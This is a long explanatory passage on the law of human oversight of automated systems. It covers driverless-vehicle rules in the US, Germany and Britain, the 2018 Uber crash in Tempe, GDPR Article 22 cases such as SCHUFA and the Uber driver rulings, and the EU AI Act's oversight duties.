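- It must also comply with French legislation on operation, which could limit the shuttle to certain streets or require someone to supervise it remotely.

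If the shuttle then crosses the Rhine into Germany, meeting the French rules no longer satisfies the driver requirement, because Article 34bis has effect only in the territory whose rules the vehicle meets. The proposal's explanatory memorandum explains that no country should have to accept driverless vehicles, or act to prevent them, merely because a neighbour allows them.

Article 34bis leaves each country to set the standard for automated driving systems, and does not require that a system drive as safely as a person. International rules may eventually narrow the differences between national standards. A UN working party has drafted a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

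The article only removes the breach that would otherwise arise from having no driver. It does not make the software a driver, so in an empty shuttle nobody holds the Convention's many other driver duties, such as stopping after an accident, unless national law assigns them. The duty to be in control raises a similar question. A memorandum to Parliament from the UK government (2021) describes the amendment as satisfying the requirement of a driver in Article 8(1), and does not mention the duties of control. The most natural reading is that a duty on "every driver" does not apply when there is no driver, but the text does not settle the matter.

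### The United States: software as driver, but without a foot

NHTSA writes the US federal motor vehicle safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency then buys some of the vehicles and tests them. The standards define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system".

In November 2015 Google asked how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It had left them out because it feared that passengers would make the car less safe by overriding the software. Google suggested that the agency could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, so that provisions mentioning a driver would not apply, or treat the software as the driver. For some provisions, such as those on warning lights, Google wanted the person in the left front seat to count as the driver.

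NHTSA (2016) reasoned in a February letter that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which meant the software. The agency added that the car still had to meet the standards, and whether it did depended largely on their exact wording.

The brake standard required a "foot control" for the service brakes. The lighting standard required a headlamp switch that the driver could work by hand or foot, and a turn signal that could be cancelled by hand. Google argued that its software would perform these functions without controls in the cabin. NHTSA agreed that software might achieve the purpose of some of these rules, but held that an interpretation could not override their plain language. "Foot" is much harder to interpret broadly than "sight" in the collision regulations, which can at least arguably mean visual information.

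Other standards had no such wording. The standard on rear visibility, for instance, requires mirrors and a camera image so that the driver can see behind the car. NHTSA accepted that this information could go to the software instead. But it had no test for whether sensors gave the software information as good as mirrors give a human driver, and concluded that it could not treat the car as compliant until it had one. For most of the disputed provisions, the agency suggested that Google seek new rules or an exemption. To get an exemption, a manufacturer has to show an equivalent level of safety.

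NHTSA (2020) later withdrew part of this reasoning, deciding that the 2016 letter had wrongly turned the agency's own test procedures into a condition of certification. The stability control test, for example, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel precisely, which is impossible in a car without a steering wheel. Under the 2020 decision, a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care could certify a car that the agency was unable to test in the prescribed way. The decision removed the obstacle of the missing tests but did not change the explicit wording about feet and hands.

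NHTSA is now rewriting those words, standard by standard. A 2022 rule on occupant protection created the necessary category by defining "manually operated driving controls". In March 2026, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed that vehicles without such controls need not display which gear they are in, since no human driver could select the wrong one. A June proposal would require a foot brake pedal only in vehicles with manual controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The required stopping distances would stay the same because they never depended on who was braking, but for a driverless car the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command.

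A proposal of October 2026 would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal and headlamp controls. According to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers could also fit cyan lamps to show other road users that the software is driving. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* that NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards and that the agency's head expected final rules soon. None of the proposals was final at that point, and the old text still applied.

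Until then a manufacturer can ask for an exemption or argue that its car already complies. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that Zoox, a robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi in July 2026, covering parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, lamps and rear visibility. The exemption lets the agency control where and how the cars operate. Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard. It began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026.

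NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000, and one of its questions is how far the certification depends on treating some standards as inapplicable. Such treatment resembles the first reading Google suggested in 2015, which the agency did not adopt. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car could comply. Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid seeking an exemption, because an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's deadline for answering the agency was 30 October, and IT之家 knew of no further developments by early December.

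These federal rules govern how manufacturers build cars. The states decide who counts as the driver when a car runs a red light. In 2017, for example, Texas made the owner of the driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law. So the software can be the "driver" under federal brake rules while a company is the operator who receives the traffic ticket.

### Germany: a person on call

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*), who must be a natural person and can deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres that it may not carry out on its own. The timing of the amendment, a year before Article 34bis took effect, may partly explain why Germany required human supervision. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's professional qualifications, which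 include technical training and a driving licence.

Suppose a driverless bus stops behind a broken-down lorry, and the only way past is across a solid white line. The bus has to alert the supervisor, propose a way round and send enough data for the supervisor to assess the proposal. If the supervisor approves, the bus drives round the lorry by itself. But if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the bus must not carry it out, even with approval. It has to go into a "minimal-risk state" instead, which means stopping with its hazard lights on in the safest place it can reach.

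In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for unusual manoeuvres and a switch for everything else. The vehicle also checks the supervisor, whose view through the cameras may be worse than the vehicle's. Like a ship's engineer on call, the supervisor does not have to watch continuously and must act mainly when the vehicle reports a problem.

The supervisor takes over only some of a driver's legal responsibility. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and remains strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. A supervisor who ignores an alert can still be personally at fault.

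German law distinguishes the technical supervisor, who does not steer, from a remote driver. An ordinance in force since December 2025 permits a person in a control centre to steer a vehicle on the road under a trial regime, and treats that person as its driver.

### Britain: companies instead of drivers

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only when someone watches the road therefore cannot qualify as self-driving, however much of the driving it does.

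Under British law, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. British law therefore has an equivalence test, which Article 34bis lacks.

The Act then moves responsibility for the driving away from the person in the car. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle is designed to hand control back to a human, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving or jumping a red light, but they remain responsible for matters like insurance and must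 take over when the system prompts them to. If the vehicle doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee each journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The regulator can fine these companies, require them to change their vehicles, or suspend an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and the company's senior managers can be liable too. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first, and the victim does not have to identify a human error. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

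Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027.

| | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what replaces the driver | The software, under federal vehicle standards | Nobody drives; the vehicle performs the driving task | Nobody drives; an authorised company answers for the driving |
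| Human supervision | No general federal requirement; states may add one | A natural person, on call | Operator must oversee journeys without a user-in-charge |
| Main burden of answering | Manufacturer for certification, state law for traffic offences | Vehicle's keeper, and the supervisor for own faults | Authorised company and licensed operator |

British law is clearest about who is accountable, because it holds the company that controls the software responsible for what the software does. The German system has an identifiable person who can stop the vehicle, but that person relies largely on the vehicle's own reports to know of a problem.

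### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, had one safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

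| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises a dangerous situation |
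| 0.2 | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) and hit her at 39. Its sensors detected her in good time, so the main technical failure was in appraising what they detected. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the lane.

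Uber had also made the car wait one second between recognising a danger and acting on it, to stop it braking for false alarms. If braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared could not prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually and alert the operator. Braking immediately at that limit, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the collision speed to roughly 15 miles an hour. Uber instead relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

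The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and that she looked up about a second before the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

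Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Supporters of human monitoring can point to the NTSB's view that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Stopping distances are consistent with this. At 44 miles an hour, a car travels about 57 metres in 2.9 seconds, which is enough distance for a driver to react in 1.5 seconds and brake hard to a stop. Herzberg was crossing several lanes, and the software had been failing to identify her correctly for longer than 2.9 seconds, whereas a person who saw her would have recognised a pedestrian at once.

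Opponents cite the same crash because the operator, Vasquez, was inattentive and her employer could have foreseen this. Her job was to watch a machine that usually drove correctly, and experiments have found that people do this badly over long periods. She had to notice that the software was failing while it reported nothing wrong.

The crash is good evidence that a person can spot what software misses, and that a company cannot rely on one person to do so for hours without support. It is weaker evidence on whether a human is the best backup. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations that the NTSB reported, Volvo's braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A second, independent automatic system might therefore have saved Herzberg even with an inattentive operator.

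### Cameras that check the driver's attention

The obvious remedy for an inattentive driver is another monitor that watches the driver. Early systems detected a hand on the steering wheel by measuring small forces on it. But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some have defeated the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. Newer cars have an infrared camera on the steering column or near the mirror. Infrared lamps light the driver's face even at night, and software estimates head position, gaze direction and how far the eyelids are closed. The car warns drivers who look away from the road for too long.

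The European Union has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have driver assistance. At 50 km/h and above, the warning must activate when a driver has looked towards areas such as the lap or the centre console for about 3.5 seconds. Vasquez's last glance down lasted roughly five seconds. The warning would have come about two and a half seconds before the impact, probably too late for her to stop but early enough to brake. Many earlier warnings during the trip might have mattered more, especially if her employer had received them.

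The required response to an ignored warning depends on who is supposed to be driving. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the system prompts them to look back, then gives more insistent warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the system must treat them as unavailable and bring the car to a controlled stop.

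UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the system drives and the person may do something else. The car must still check that the person is available to take over, using signs such as eye movements, blinking or the use of controls. If it needs to hand over control, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the person has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights flashing.

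At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Slowing to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The car must therefore drive safely without help for about half a kilometre, which is far more than Uber's system was designed to do. Under this regulation, the driver is not an emergency backup, and a system that cannot manage those seconds alone should not be on the market in this category.

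The camera measures where the driver's eyes point, which is better evidence of watching than the button on a ship's bridge. But a driver can stare at the road while thinking of something else, and the camera cannot detect whether the driver has understood what the car is about to do. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), part of an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars with "Full Self-Driving" engaged, NHTSA asked whether the car adequately warned drivers of its intended responses. If a car gives no sign that it is about to run a red light, even a driver who is watching the road may have too little time to correct it.

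## Decisions about individuals that may not be left to a machine

A bank that refuses a loan, or a platform that closes a driver's account, can seriously harm a person without any physical accident. For such decisions, EU law requires more than human supervision of the software. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

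The remote master of a ship or the technical supervisor of a German bus mostly oversees a process that runs by itself. Article 22 instead makes a person part of the decision, what Baum and Laux call a gate.

### The prohibition and its exceptions

The main guidance on Article 22 is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators. The guidelines treat the "right" as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person concerned objects. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed them.

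Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. The guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job, who may need software to draw up a shortlist. If a less intrusive method would work as well, the exception does not apply.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. Such laws often concern fraud and tax evasion. The guidelines also class speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions.
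- The person has given explicit consent.

The conditions are tighter for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. According to the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, distinguishes in *What are the ADM safeguards?* between "human intervention", which comes after an automated decision, and "human involvement", which comes while the decision is being made and keeps it outside the rules on automated decisions. Human intervention starts only when the affected person asks for it, so an automated loan refusal stands until then.

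### What a person has to contribute

Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

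A bank employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the software's recommendation lacks authority, unless the manager also looks at the file. An employee who does not know what a credit score measures lacks competence. An employee who sees only the score, without the applicant's income or the history behind an old debt, can do little except repeat the software's recommendation.

National regulators have added to this list. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's AEPD, recommends assessing a person's capacity, diligence and independence as well as their authority and competence. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates a decision "based solely on automated processing" with one that involves no meaningful human intervention. These readings reduce the weakness Baum and Laux identified in the wording of Article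 22 because they test what the human did.

Software may therefore do two of the four tasks, collecting the data and making a first appraisal. A person must reappraise the case and be able to intervene. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, remains responsible for the result. Article 22 does not require the controller to assign the decision to a named person.

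### A credit score that was already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a dispute about who had made a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

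Under that argument, OQ could not have obtained the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which a person subject to an automated decision is entitled. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no such information, and the lender could not have given it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU required that there be a decision, that it rest solely on automated processing, and that it have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Software had produced the score, so the second condition was easily met. On the effects, the Court relied on a finding by the German court that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is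 itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The CJEU added that treating the score as mere preparation would let organisations get around the rule by dividing the work between them.

Under the judgment, the score would be a decision even if a bank employee had signed the refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment relies heavily on the German court's description of the banks' practice. Another court might find that lenders in its country weigh a score against many other factors, and reach the opposite result.

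The test also has the odd consequence that a more accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because sensible lenders will follow it more often. This is awkward for a credit agency, which cannot control how lenders use its scores. But it follows from the rule's purpose, because when a score settles nearly every case, a machine is in effect deciding about the applicant, however well founded the score is.

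### Two employees in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with human review inside a single company. On 4 April 2023 it gave three linked judgments on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one of them, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts permanently for alleged fraud. The closures ended their income from the platform.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a procedure in which software with dozens of rules looked for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków, Poland, then had to examine other facts and circumstances under internal protocols before confirming or ruling out the fraud. Both had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, so on paper no account could be closed without two people's consent.

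In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account and found meaningful human intervention. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The Court of Appeal reversed the finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the court found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act".

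The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person really had intervened. Neither Article 22 nor the guidelines requires a conversation before a decision with human involvement, so the court appears to have treated the interview as evidence of that involvement. Uber could presumably have relied on other evidence, such as notes of which records the employees had opened, or figures showing how often they rejected the software's flags.

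The judgment is therefore a ruling on proof as much as on principle. The Kraków team may have examined the files carefully, with Uber failing to show it. Placing that risk on the company makes sense because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a driver cannot find out what happened in an office in another country.

The other two cases were mainly about information. Ola's drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* records. The district court had already classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as an automated decision. The drivers' lawyer, quoted by UK Human Rights Blog (2021), knew of no earlier finding of that kind for workers under Article 22. Metikoš's Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) reports that the appeal court largely granted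 the drivers' requests. Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that it owed €584,000 in penalty payments by October 2023.

### An AI system that audits every refusal

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and its software refuses 3,000 of them. A second AI system, from a different supplier, checks every refusal and flags 150 as doubtful. An experienced employee with full authority reviews those 150 files and reverses 60. Careful sampling shows that only about 15 of the other 2,850 refusals are mistaken. A team of hurried clerks reading all 3,000 files might well do worse.

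A person took part in the decisions on the 150 applicants but not in those on the other 2,850. Article 22 protects each individual against "a decision", so good review of one applicant's file does not help the next applicant. The second system does not change the basis for the refusal, because the absence of a flag is also the output of automated processing. The employees who set the flagging threshold made a choice about the process in general, without considering any particular applicant's data.

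Accuracy cannot fill this gap, because Article 22, unlike SOLAS, has no equivalence test. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's overview, links the provision to human dignity and says it aims to protect people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". If that is the aim, even a perfect auditor would not cure the breach.

The lender could reply that more applicants would be wrongly refused if tired clerks replaced the auditor. This objection is serious, and dignity alone may not answer it for somebody who would rather have the correct result. But it depends on the auditor detecting the errors that matter. The auditor and the lending system work from the same file, so if the file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, both will treat it as the applicant's. Sampling will miss the error too unless the samplers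 contact the applicant, and so will a reviewer who only reads the file. Human involvement therefore helps most where the reviewer can ask questions, as Uber did with the driver it interviewed.

The lender could instead lawfully send all 3,000 refusals to employees. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours a month, or the work of three or four people. The auditor could help by pointing out the weak spots in each file, as long as the employees did not simply follow it. If they almost always followed it, a court could apply the reasoning in *SCHUFA* and treat the auditor's verdict as the decision.

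The lender could also rely on an exception and let the software decide openly. Automated auditing would be appropriate there, since the guidelines recommend regular testing of algorithms as a safeguard, alongside the applicant's right to reach a human. But the lender would struggle to show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts when four employees could do the work, and consent is doubtful if applicants have no real alternative.

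Ride allocation is a harder case because software matches drivers with passengers in seconds, and no employee could examine each match. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* reports that drivers launched a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, the claimant foundation argues that automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22 and that no exception applies.

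One ride is worth only a few euros, so Uber may argue that a single allocation does not significantly affect anyone. The foundation points to the cumulative effect. A preliminary report it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera estimated that 48 per cent of drivers in its Dutch data were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested these figures.

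### A person who approves everything

Suppose the lender does hire four employees, and they approve all 3,000 refusals every month. This defeats the purpose of Article 22 and does not clearly satisfy its words, although a common complaint is that it does satisfy them. The words concern what a decision is "based" on, and if the employees add nothing, the decision is still based on the software's output alone. The guidelines take this view, and the Amsterdam court reached the same result with two employees per case.

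Rubber-stamping is hard to prove, because diligent reviewers might also approve every refusal if every refusal was right. Suppose a reviewer has checked 500 files, the software was wrong in 2 per cent of them, and a careful reviewer would catch half of those errors. A careful reviewer would be expected to reverse about five decisions and would have a less than 1 per cent chance of reversing none, so a record of no reversals would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But if the software is wrong in only one file in a thousand, the same careful reviewer has a 78 per cent chance of reversing none.

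As software improves, the approval rate becomes weaker evidence of whether anyone is really deciding. A court would have to look at how long reviewers spent on each file, what they opened besides the software's recommendation, and whether they could explain a decision in their own words. An employer who allows thirty seconds per file leaves reviewers almost no chance to decide for themselves. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers given enough time exercise independent judgement, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they do.

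### Legislators loosen the rule, and California tightens it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. The lender in the example could then rely on that exception without explaining why it had not hired four employees. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The amendment is separate from the Omnibus on AI that took effect in July 2026. It is still a proposal, so the present text applies until it becomes law.

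Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Under these rules the lender's two AI systems could lawfully refuse all 3,000 applicants, as long as each applicant could then reach a person with the power to reverse the refusal.

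The Act also writes the regulators' test into law. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* explains that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under *Article 22A*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in an unofficial copy, anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, a question close to the one in *SCHUFA*. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator's guidance requires a decision-maker with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge it.

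Under Article 22D, however, ministers may make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to disqualify a thirty-second review, or to accept a procedure much like Uber's. If they decided that reviewing only the flagged cases was enough for every case, the auditing scheme would count as human involvement and applicants would lose the safeguards. The wording of the power does not require ministers to use it that way, but the power lets them change the definition more easily than if a new Act of Parliament were needed.

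From January 2027, businesses making decisions on matters such as lending, housing and employment must follow California privacy regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside these rules, a business needs a human reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European one, but a business that fails it mainly has to notify people and offer them an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

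California went further on dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on automated employment decisions in October 2025, but in September 2026 the state adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer there cannot defend such a dismissal by showing that a second AI system checked the first, for the same reason that the European lender cannot. Employers will probably argue, as Uber did, that a member of staff had agreed to the decision.

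## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European lender with two AI systems must also comply with the EU AI Act, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, does not apply when an employee genuinely decides an application. The AI Act regulates the scoring software itself, so the lender would still have to assign people to oversee it even if employees decided every application.

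The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this conclusion, although they are not binding and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement does not affect a system's risk class because it cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reads the draft the same way.

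Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, reports a narrower position in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*: inserting a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output. This would leave room for an exemption where the person can. The law firms' account makes more sense, because such an exemption would let a provider escape the duty to design for human oversight by promising that a person will oversee the system.

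### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity check. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends largely on the purpose its provider describes. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose assistant sold for every kind of work is high-risk if the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

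The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the oversight duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Courts have therefore had no occasion to test any interpretation of the oversight rules as binding duties.

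As the Act stood in May 2026, a system already on the market before the original start date came under the duties only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that monitors the pressure in a city heating company's pipes and closes valves when a pipe is about to burst has a safety function, because its provider intends it to prevent harm. Software that only adjusts the pressure to save fuel does not have a safety function under the amended definition.

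The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit a requirement of the AI Act for products where other EU product law already protects people at least as well. In principle, it could do so for human oversight. But the Commission would be comparing two sets of rules, so a manufacturer could not avoid the requirement by showing that its software outperforms a person.

### What the provider must design

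Article 14 governs how providers design high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the consolidated text, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the article unchanged.

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, so oversight is partly meant to address risks that remain even in a well-engineered system.

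Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In recruitment software, a button that restores a rejected applicant would be a built-in measure, and an instruction that a recruiter should read some of the rejected applications would be a measure for the deployer.

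Paragraph 4 turns to the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
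- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities mainly support sensing and appraising, and the last two support intervening. They are much harder to provide for some systems than for others. Stopping a recruitment tool is easy, since the applications can wait. Stopping the heating company's system may leave a valve closed in freezing weather, so its provider has to work out beforehand which valve position is safe.

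The provider may also find it difficult to understand a system's limitations. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software extracts information from each CV, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. If the software misses a qualification because of an unusual page layout, the applicant gets a low score and the recruiter may never see the CV. Punzi and colleagues warn that the provider may be unable to get enough information from the model's developer to demonstrate compliance, and that this weakens the employer's oversight. They have not yet measured how much their checklist helps.

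Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second person follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten. The real rate will probably fall between the two, because both people are looking at the same blurred picture.

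The double verification rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators make that decision, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But the exception covers the users for whom a false match may lead to an arrest. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26(10) still bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. That wording resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, and a proper check of the match by one officer might satisfy it.

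### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must take measures to ensure they use the system according to the provider's instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to "assign human oversight to natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus reduced the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their AI literacy, but it kept this stricter rule for overseers.

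Paragraph 5 separately requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

The Act requires natural persons to carry out oversight, but it requires the deployer, usually a company, to monitor. This difference in wording is good evidence that the legislators did not treat oversight and monitoring as the same thing, although the overseers must also be able to monitor. Paragraph 5 does not prevent the company from using software to monitor error rates or unusual outputs.

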